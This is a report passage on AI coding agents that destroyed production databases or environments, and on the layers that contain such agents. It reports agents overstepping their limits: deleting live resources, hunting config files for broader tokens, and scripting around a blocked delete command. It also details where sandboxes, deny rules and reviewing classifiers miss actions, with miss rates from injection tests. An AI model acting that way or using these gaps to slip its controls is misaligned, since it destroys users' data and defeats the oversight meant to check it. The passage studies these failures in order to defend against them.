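Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save him $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing about a hundred new resources in the plan when he expected five or six. He had set the agent to skip permission prompts, so it was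 already building them while he wondered why there were so many.

Grigorev stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, where the old file, which listed the production resources, replaced the new one. It then proposed to finish the job with "destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this sensible and let the command run. It would have been right for the list he had in mind, but the file now listed the live database, network and servers.

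Grigorev at first expected only some downtime, because Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, made a backup every night. But the backups had disappeared with the database. To get help that night, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to his bill. AWS support found a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

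He writes that by delegating the three Terraform commands he "removed the last safety layer". It was the last one under his control, but the permission prompts might not have prevented the deletion. He knew the agent was about to run "destroy" and agreed with it, so he might well have approved a prompt that showed only the command. If he had read a list of what the command would delete, he would have had a better chance of stopping it.

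Terraform and AWS also have settings that block the deletion of a database, but he turned them on only afterwards. They would have worked even if he had noticed nothing, although he acknowledges that anyone with the right access can remove them from the command line. An agent with his credentials could presumably do the same. He told Rootly about a post in which a user blocked an agent from running a particular deletion command, and the agent wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. The story is secondhand but plausible, since blocking one command doesn't block others with the same effect.

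### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that part of AWS went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said that Kiro decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

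Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It described a limited event that affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon said a role, which is a set of permissions, had the wrong settings, which could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied what Kiro did.

The two accounts are compatible. An agent that inherits an overly broad role can do whatever the role allows, and the role is already too broad before the agent inherits it. Amazon is right that a person or a script could have caused the same outage. But a person with too much access may never think of deleting the whole environment to fix a problem, so the choice of action matters as well as the role.

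Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access after the event, which suggests that this access had not required peer review before. If so, the two-person approval in the press account either did not apply to the operator's role or was a Kiro rule that could be bypassed using that role.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says its systems then let the error spread further than they should have. It denies that AI-written code caused any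 of the outages.

According to Amazon, a person made the change in the March incident, no agent used anyone's permissions, and a limit on how far one mistake could spread was missing or too weak. The incident belongs with ordinary software accidents unless better evidence emerges.

### Disabled, bypassed or never there

In the table, "disabled" means someone switched off a working safeguard. "Bypassed" means the safeguard still worked, but the agent's action took a path it did not cover. "Never there" means nobody had put the safeguard in place, even if it was available.

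| Case | Safeguard | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Confirmation and 48-hour delay | Bypassed |
| PocketOS | Token limited to its task | Never there |
| PocketOS | Customer's own backup, separate and recent | Never there |
| Replit | Separate development and live databases | Never there |
| Replit | Enforced code freeze | Never there |
| Grigorev | The agent's permission prompts | Disabled |
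| Grigorev | Deletion protection | Never there |
| Grigorev | Backup that outlives the database | Never there, as far as he could see |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Approval by a second person | Bypassed or never there, depending on the account |

The PocketOS delay is the clearest bypass. It counts as bypassed, even though the API never had a delay, because it protected the same volume against the same action when it was requested through a different route. The agent did not create the API route, which Railway's customers were already using for their scripts. Boeing, by contrast, built the path around the column cutout specifically for MCAS.

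Lemkin's freeze and the rules in PocketOS's project files count as backstops that were never there, because both were only instructions telling the controller to restrain itself. Instructions may well make a bad action less likely, but a backstop has to work even when the agent ignores them.

Most of the entries are omissions, but the agents still contributed to the loss of protection. PocketOS and Grigorev had both worked for some time with the same gaps, protected by a person who knew which database was live and hesitated before deleting anything. That protection was not part of any permission setting, so it was lost when an agent took over the work, without anyone having to switch it off.

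## Which safeguards can stay in force beneath an AI agent?

A safeguard can stay in force beneath an AI agent if something other than the agent's model enforces it and the agent's credentials can't change it. Narrow credentials, sandboxes, fixed rules, delayed deletion and protected backups can meet this test, but instructions can't. Approval prompts meet it in principle, but people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model approve actions in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In Anthropic's tests, the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but it still missed some.

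### Instructions and enforcement

Instructions and training affect what an agent tries to do, but whether it succeeds depends on software outside the model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when describing Codex's Full Access mode. OpenAI has trained the model to obey its policy in that mode too, but nothing on the user's computer enforces the policy.

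Claude Code has an intermediate safeguard. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, a second model that reviews the agent's actions treats this as a reason to block any push. Such a system would have given Lemkin's code freeze at Replit some force. But the boundary exists only in the conversation, and the message that set it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

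### A repair that reaches production

Suppose a company's test database won't start, and an employee asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent has a token that can delete any database in the company's hosting account. It decides to delete the test database's storage and rebuild the database, but it uses the wrong identifier and asks the hosting service to delete the production database's storage instead. The table shows what happens if only one layer is in force.

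| Only layer in force | Does production survive? |
|---|---|
| Instruction to leave production alone | No, because the agent thinks it is obeying |
| Token limited to the test environment | Yes |
| Sandbox that blocks the hosting service | Yes, but the agent can't repair the test database either |
| Sandbox that allows the hosting service | No |
| Rule against one delete command | Only if the agent uses that command |
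| Rule at the hosting service against deleting production | Yes |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Backup the token can't alter | No, but the company can restore most of the data |
| Approval by the employee | Probably not |
| Approval by a second model | Probably |

### Credentials limited to one task

If the agent has a narrow token, the hosting service refuses any request outside the token's scope. The service keeps its own record of which database is which, so the agent's mix-up doesn't change what the token allows. The token offers no protection inside its scope, so the agent could still wreck the test database.

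The main drawback is that someone has to work out what the task needs and create a token for it. If the token is too narrow, the agent stops with an error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which an agent responded to an authentication error by searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent found its token in much the same way. A narrow token therefore protects production only if the agent can't get hold of broader ones.

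Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the secrets to install what the project needs. The agent then works without them and, by default, offline, so it can't do work that requires those secrets, such as checking a repair against a live service.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox makes the operating system block certain actions by a program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the one in Claude Code, which uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, the agent's shell commands can change files only in the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. Any script or program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

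A sandbox needs to restrict both network access and file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out private files such as login keys, and that one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

In the repair example, the sandbox protects the employee's computer better than it protects the database. Its default settings let commands read almost every file on the machine, so the agent can read a stray token in another folder unless someone blocks that folder. The proxy would stop the deletion if the hosting service were not on the approved list, but the agent needs access to that service if it also hosts the test database. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to delete the test database from a request to delete the production database.

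Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the agent's built-in file tools and any MCP servers run directly on the user's machine. An MCP server for the hosting service could therefore send the deletion request even if the sandbox blocked the address for shell commands. Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine isolates these tools and servers too, but data can still leak through any network connection left open.

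Some common tools, such as Docker, which runs software in containers, have to run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and the request goes through the ordinary permission process. A setting removes this option. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox should change that default too, because a warning is easy to miss when an agent is working unattended.

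### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule checks each action against a list before the action runs and produces the same result every time. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off all permission prompts. Such rules take almost no time to run and don't interrupt anyone.

Rules that match the wording of a command can miss a script that sends the same request another way. Anthropic acknowledges that when one optional feature is on, the agent can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match. Codex always requires approval for outside tools labeled destructive, but it depends on the tool's developer to apply the label.

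A rule at the hosting service avoids the wording problem because it checks the database itself. The service can refuse to delete any database marked as protected, whichever program sends the request. Grigorev's deletion protection works roughly like this. The agent's token must not be able to remove the mark, so someone with different credentials has to remove it before a legitimate deletion.

### Delayed deletion and protected backups

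A delay like Railway's 48 hours works only if the agent cannot skip it and someone notices the mistake before it ends. A company will notice the loss of its production database within minutes, but it may not notice the loss of an old archive for weeks.

With delayed deletion, the company keeps paying for storage during the delay and has to wait even when it wants the data gone. The delay also doesn't protect a database that an agent empties or overwrites without deleting it, as happened at Replit.

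A protected backup covers those cases. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes backups that no user, role or agent, not even the account's administrator, can alter or delete once they are written. Snowflake, a data storage company, argues that an agent needs broad authority to do useful work, and that this authority extends to backups kept in the same account under the same roles. Snowflake sells these protected backups, but its argument fits what happened to PocketOS and Grigorev, whose ordinary backups disappeared along with their databases.

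A backup can't recover work done since the last copy. If the company copies its database once a night, it loses up to 24 hours of changes, or 12 on average. Nobody can delete an immutable copy early, even if it contains something the company should not have kept. Backups also can't undo an agent's data leaks or payments.

### How well people review prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier article put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users are careless, and Anthropic therefore ran an experiment.

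In one study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a specially built coding environment without being told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

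Anthropic's counts also show that a person would add little behind the classifier. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If people and the classifier had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16. The second layer seems weakest on the cases that the first layer misses, as with automatic emergency braking beneath an automated driving system.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than working programmers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model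 graded the sessions.

People review an agent's actions better when they are asked to approve larger pieces of work less often. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. In the repair example, an employee who sees a delete command and a long identifier has little reason to refuse, because they expect the agent to delete something. A colleague who sees "delete the production database, last used one minute ago" is much more likely to catch the mistake.

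### How well models review actions

Anthropic's classifier checks an action in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons at more length and can clear it. The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises the share of real dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

Codex uses a reviewing model only when the agent attempts an action outside its sandbox. The reviewer approves or refuses the action based on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do, and it explains its decision.

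| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: commands in the experiment with testers | 11% |
| OpenAI: invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: invented attacks that plant hostile instructions | 0.7% |

The first row comes closest to the incidents at PocketOS and Replit, but its rate is the least precise. It is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The last row covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the miss rate to 9.8 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to block.

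Outside firms have tested the reviewers too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks it had been shown and a set it had not. In a test Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 percent of attempts when the agent had full access and 5.8 percent when Codex's reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

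None of Trajectory's 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the classifier on. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded with it off, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the protection the classifier beneath them provides.

The classifier would probably block the deletion in the repair example, because its default rules cover searching for stray tokens and deleting a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But Anthropic found that the classifier's misses are usually actions it correctly identified as dangerous but wrongly classified as having the user's consent. It could make the same error here by treating the request to repair the test database as consent to the deletion.

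Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to win approval. It also withholds what the agent's tools return, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. The classifier may therefore have no information showing that the identifier in the request belongs to production. The classifier also comes from the same company as the agent, so the two may make the same mistakes.

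Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer can't be relied on against a model that hides its intentions. The reviewer also never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### Current defaults and who can change them

Claude Code used to ask the user before most actions. Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and current versions start interactive sessions with the classifier turned on for every plan. Codex still relies mainly on its sandbox and asks the user about anything outside it.

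| Layer | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: review by the classifier | On in interactive sessions | The user or an administrator |
| Claude Code: deny rules | None until someone writes them | Whoever controls the settings |
| Claude Code: sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user enables it | The user |
| Codex: sandbox | On, with no network access for commands | The user, unless an administrator requires it |
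| Codex: approval for actions outside the sandbox | By the user | The user, who can also hand it to the reviewing model |

Both products have a mode that removes most of these protections at once. In Codex, a single option turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. In Claude Code, "bypass permissions" skips nearly all prompts and the classifier, though deny rules still apply. Anthropic lets administrators forbid this mode and advises using it only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage. OpenAI gives its own staff less freedom than its customers. Its *Running Codex safely* shows company settings that require the sandbox and restrict which addresses the agent can reach.

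An agent should not be able to change its own safeguards. Codex makes its configuration folder inside the project read-only, and the operating system enforces this. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session with the classifier or in bypass mode, which presumably prevents a downloaded project from changing how the agent is supervised. The classifier also blocks the agent from editing its own permissions, typing into its own control window or launching a second agent without safeguards. These blocks are useful but rely on a model's judgment, so the read-only folder is the stronger protection.

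### Do strict layers push people to switch everything off?

Critics object that strict permissions make agents useless, and that frustrated users then remove every protection. Good evidence supports the second claim. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of its active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

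OpenAI found the same among its own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which let the agent run any Python program it wrote. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

But people mostly resist interruptions, and a safeguard can be strict without interrupting anyone. A token with narrow permissions, a protected backup and a delay on deletion all work without prompting the user. A sandbox requires approval only for actions that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Reviewing the other 720 would have taken a person three hours at 15 seconds each. The reviewing model blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

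Those counts measure only interruptions, so they don't show whether a safer route might produce worse work. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted the classifier complete about 25 percent more code changes, but those customers may have been more productive already. Neither figure directly measures how many tasks fail because of the safeguards.

The objection is stronger for sandboxes, since a developer who needs Docker every day will find a way around one that forbids it. Keeping the exception small helps, and Anthropic advises giving a tool write access to one extra folder instead of letting it run outside the sandbox. Claude Code also suspends the broadest "always allow" rules while the classifier is on, so that a rule the user wrote months ago doesn't silently exempt the riskiest commands from the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend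 is incomplete.

A company can therefore relax the prompts and keep the other safeguards. If the token doesn't give access to production and nobody can access the backups, an employee who stops reading prompts puts much less at risk.

### OpenAI's central halt system

The layers so far limit what one agent can do, but a system OpenAI described in November 2026 stops the model behind the agent. *Control Room* covers work across the company's research computers, including training, testing and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

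凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's account, describes the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models at work. If they detect a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because that software stores recent permissions for a short time.

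Control Room resembles a cut-out in the heating element's own circuit. It cuts off the agent's access to the model, without which the agent can't choose another action, so it doesn't rely on the agent to stop. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt OpenAI's most advanced research. The company has accepted the risk of such a false activation in exchange for a safeguard that nobody can disable unnoticed.

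The system now covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public products run on a different, more centralized system with separate shutdown procedures. Control Room also depends on the monitors or a person recognizing the problem. Even then, 35 seconds is long enough for an agent to do serious damage, since the PocketOS agent deleted a production database in nine. A central halt can prevent further damage, but it can't replace an access token with narrow permissions or a protected backup.

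## Which rules require the safeguard to be separate from the controller?

US law requires nuclear power plants to keep their protection systems separate from the systems that control the reactor. The main international standard for process plants has a similar requirement, and aviation rules come close by requiring designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe. No binding rule requires this separation for AI agents in general. A backup is optional under the European Union's AI Act, and the guidance that governments published on agents in 2026 is voluntary.

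A rule can require that a safeguard exist, that it be independent of the controller, or that it keep working after later changes. A building code might require a thermal cut-out on every water heater but let the cut-out share the controller's temperature probe. A stricter code might require a separate probe but still let an installer bypass the cut-out later.

### Nuclear power

The US rule, General Design Criterion 24, is binding and appears in *10 CFR 50 App A*, an appendix to the federal licensing regulations for reactors. It requires that the failure of any single part of the control system, or the failure or removal of any single part that control and protection share, leave "intact a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" of the protection system. What remains must therefore be able to survive another failure.

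Suppose a reactor has three pressure sensors and shuts down when two of them read high. The control system uses one of the same sensors to decide when to run the heaters that raise the pressure. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the heaters stay on and the pressure climbs until the reactor needs to shut down. Only two sensors still work, and both have to read high to trigger the shutdown. One more failure would prevent it, so the design does not meet Criterion 24. The criterion allows shared sensors, but the designer has to compensate for the sharing, for example by adding a fourth sensor. Three would then still work after the fault, and any two of them could shut the reactor down.

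Criterion 20 requires a protection system that starts automatically. Another binding rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers later changes. It requires a plant's owner to get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making any change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. Before installing a new digital controller, the owner therefore has to work out how it could affect the protection system.

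Staff can still bypass part of a protection system for maintenance, but IEEE 603 requires the control room to display the bypass for as long as it lasts. The family with the bridged cut-out had no such display. IEEE 603 is one of several engineering standards that federal rules make binding. Which ones apply to a plant depends partly on when it was licensed, according to NRC guidance.

The NRC does not require separation in every case. In its guidance for research and test reactors, it assumes that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separation, though high-power test reactors may need it.

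These rules may change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October the commission finalized its first major reactor rule under a presidential order to speed up licensing, a narrower rule on reusing test data from government projects. Criterion 24 was still in the regulations in August, when CustomsMobile, which republishes them, last checked its copy.

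### Process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down when it leaves its safe range. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems is IEC 61511. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires the ordinary control system to be "separate and independent" enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the company builds the control system to the safety standard too. The current edition, from 2016, keeps the rule.

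The standard also restricts shared parts. If a valve's failure would require a safety function to act, that function may not rely on the same valve unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. An ordinary control system can count as a protection layer, but a company may credit it with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

Some plants run control and safety on one integrated platform, which saves on training and spare parts. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* warns that one software bug could then affect both, and that programmers are more likely to change a safety protection by accident.

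IEC 61511 allows staff to bypass a safeguard when necessary, for example to replace a sensor. The plant may keep running during the bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must also have written procedures for controlling the bypass and clearing it afterwards. According to Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, staff usually assess the risk, put compensating measures in place, apply the bypass for a limited time, and then return the safety function to service.

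A time limit on a bypass matters because the compensating measure is often a person watching a gauge. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or one in 100 at best with exceptional care. If an operator who misses one demand in ten stands in for an automatic trip that misses one in 100, the risk is ten times higher while the bypass lasts. An eight-hour repair then carries as much risk as 80 hours of normal running, which a plant might well accept, but a bypass left in place for a year carries as much risk as ten years of normal running.

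The standard requires an analysis of how any permanent change to the safety system would affect safety, and authorization before work begins. A new controller might threaten the safety system without altering any part of it. The US federal workplace safety agency's rule on hazardous chemical processes covers that case by requiring employers to review any change to equipment, technology or procedures that is not a like-for-like replacement.

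That US rule is binding. IEC 61511 is a voluntary standard, but regulators commonly treat it as good practice, so a company that departs from it may have to show that its own method is as safe.

### Aviation

The main system safety rule for large airplanes in the United States, 14 CFR 25.1309, is binding, but it regulates outcomes and does not require a separate safety system. Under its 2024 revision, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours, and "must not result from a single failure." When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the ban on single failures was in its guidance but not in the rule.

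A designer can comply with the ban by using an independent monitor, a second sensor or a limit on what the controller can do. But the ban applies only to conditions that the manufacturer and the FAA classify as catastrophic. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The new wording alone would not have prevented that mistake.

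The revision also covers hidden failures, such as a backstop that has stopped working without anyone noticing. If a hidden failure could last for more than one flight and combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer must show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed one in 1,000. These requirements apply to broken safeguards and do not directly cover a safeguard that a new function suspends on purpose, as MCAS suspended the column cutout.

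Another binding rule, 14 CFR 25.672, comes closer to the MCAS problem. It requires that pilots be able to counteract a failure in an automatic flight-control system, without exceptional skill or strength, by either switching the system off or moving the flight controls in the normal direction. Because the rule accepts either method, a manufacturer can remove a safeguard that works when the pilot pulls back on the controls and rely instead on a switch that the pilot has to find.

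Congress responded to the two MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew. It also requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of critical design features to the manufacturer's own employees.

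The act also directed the FAA to make applicants analyze significant changes to existing designs at the level of the whole airplane, using realistic pilot response times. The joint authorities' review had found both missing in Boeing's case. In 2024 the FAA required companies that design and build aircraft to adopt safety management systems, which include a hazard analysis of each new or revised system. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a disabled safeguard, but they do not forbid disabling it.

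ASTM F3269, the standard for run-time assurance, requires engineers to establish confidence in the monitor, the switch and the backup by conventional means, so that the safety argument does not depend on the complex controller. The standard is voluntary, although a manufacturer can propose it to a regulator as a way of meeting a binding rule. It is written for the designer of a new function and does not protect older safeguards elsewhere in the aircraft.

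### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding and sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The requirements were due to take effect from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, in some cases to August 2028. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under separate legislation.

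Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. It allows developers to achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans." A developer could add an independent backstop or try to make the AI itself more robust, and even a backup would not need separate sensors or logic.

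Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This helps only if they notice the problem in time. The operator in Uber's test car was also able to take over, but noticed the danger too late.

The act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the system's developer did not plan for and that affects its compliance or purpose. But this applies only to changes in the AI system. An engineer who connects an approved AI controller to an older plant and switches off one of the plant's trips has changed the plant, so other law must cover that change. The act's list of high-risk uses also does not include an ordinary coding agent with access to a company's database.

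### Guidance on AI in industrial systems

Nine agencies from seven countries addressed that older plant in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The introduction lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of adding AI. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

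They recommend testing an AI system for its effects on safety before connecting it, as with any new equipment, and limiting its active control unless a person is involved. If the AI performs badly, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, and the AI is the right part to bypass because the plant can run without it.

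In their guidance, all of which is voluntary, the agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. An AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance can work this way, which leaves it no path to disable a trip. An AI that adjusts the process directly needs access to the network. For that case, CISA and its partners suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points where a person can step in, but they do not ask for the safety system to be independent of the AI.

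### Guidance on AI agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends several overlapping layers of security, including "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override." Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, and deleting critical records should be among them.

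Much of this amounts to keeping the guardrail independent of the controller, though the agencies don't define how separate it has to be. One suggestion is a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. If both agents run on the same model, they could make the same mistake.

The agencies also recognize that an agent may disable a protection to do its job. Their example is an agent that must keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They advise modeling the threats before adding an agent to an existing system and regularly testing whether it can bypass the safeguards. They do not specifically advise listing existing safeguards and confirming that each still works once the agent is in place. They do advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, where losing a safeguard would matter less. PocketOS and Grigorev had already given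 agents access to live customer and student data.

In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises companies that train and test the most capable agents. US agencies now write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because of an executive order, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The ten practices are voluntary and include giving agents no more access than their tasks need, enforcing policy automatically, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

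They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. The deletion at PocketOS would probably qualify, but Grigorev's probably would not, because he agreed to the command that deleted his database. A company that counted only control incidents could therefore miss cases in which a person removed the safeguard. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask companies to set criteria for near misses, which would help them learn from times when a safeguard worked.

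NIST plans more specific guidance that adapts its catalog of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but the only outline it has published so far covers predictive AI. On November 9, NIST (2026) also announced a draft report on attacks against agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

### The missing requirement for agents

The table compares the fields by what their rules and guidance require.

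| Field | A safeguard must exist | It must be independent | Later changes must leave it working | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | Yes | Yes | Yes, through review and sometimes advance approval | Binding |
| Process plants | Where the risk analysis calls for one | Yes, unless the control system meets the safety standard too | Yes, through change review and limits on bypasses | Voluntary standard; US change review is binding |
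| Large airplanes | Where needed to meet the safety target | In effect, for catastrophic failures | Review of changes, with no ban on disabling it | Binding |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Resilience required, backup optional | No | New assessment if the AI changes substantially | Binding, on a phased timetable |
| AI agents in general | Recommended | Partly recommended | Not specifically addressed | Voluntary |

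The rules for nuclear power and process plants include all three requirements. Aviation rules have the same effect, as long as the manufacturer classifies the danger correctly. All of these fields allow some changes that weaken a safeguard, but someone has to examine each change first. The most direct ban is in road-vehicle law, where UN Regulation 171 forbids driver-assistance systems from deactivating an emergency system that is switched on.

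US federal agencies must follow NIST's existing security controls, which require them to analyze how a change to a system would affect security before they make it. Adding an agent would normally count as such a change. A private company may have a similar process, but a developer who installs a coding agent on a laptop usually doesn't need anyone's permission.

When Grigorev set the agent to skip permission prompts, he authorized his own bypass, with no compensating measure and no end date. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, a plant could not have disabled a trip on those terms. The standard's requirements would be excessive for an agent that edits a draft web page, but regulators already relax separation requirements where little can go wrong, as the NRC does for most research reactors. The case for review is stronger when an agent can delete a company's only copy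 of its customer records.

A rule about later changes would not have been enough in the database incidents. Most of the safeguards missing at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club had never existed, so a reviewer who checked only that the agent left existing protections working would have approved all three. Such a rule has to come with a requirement that certain safeguards exist, such as a backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete.
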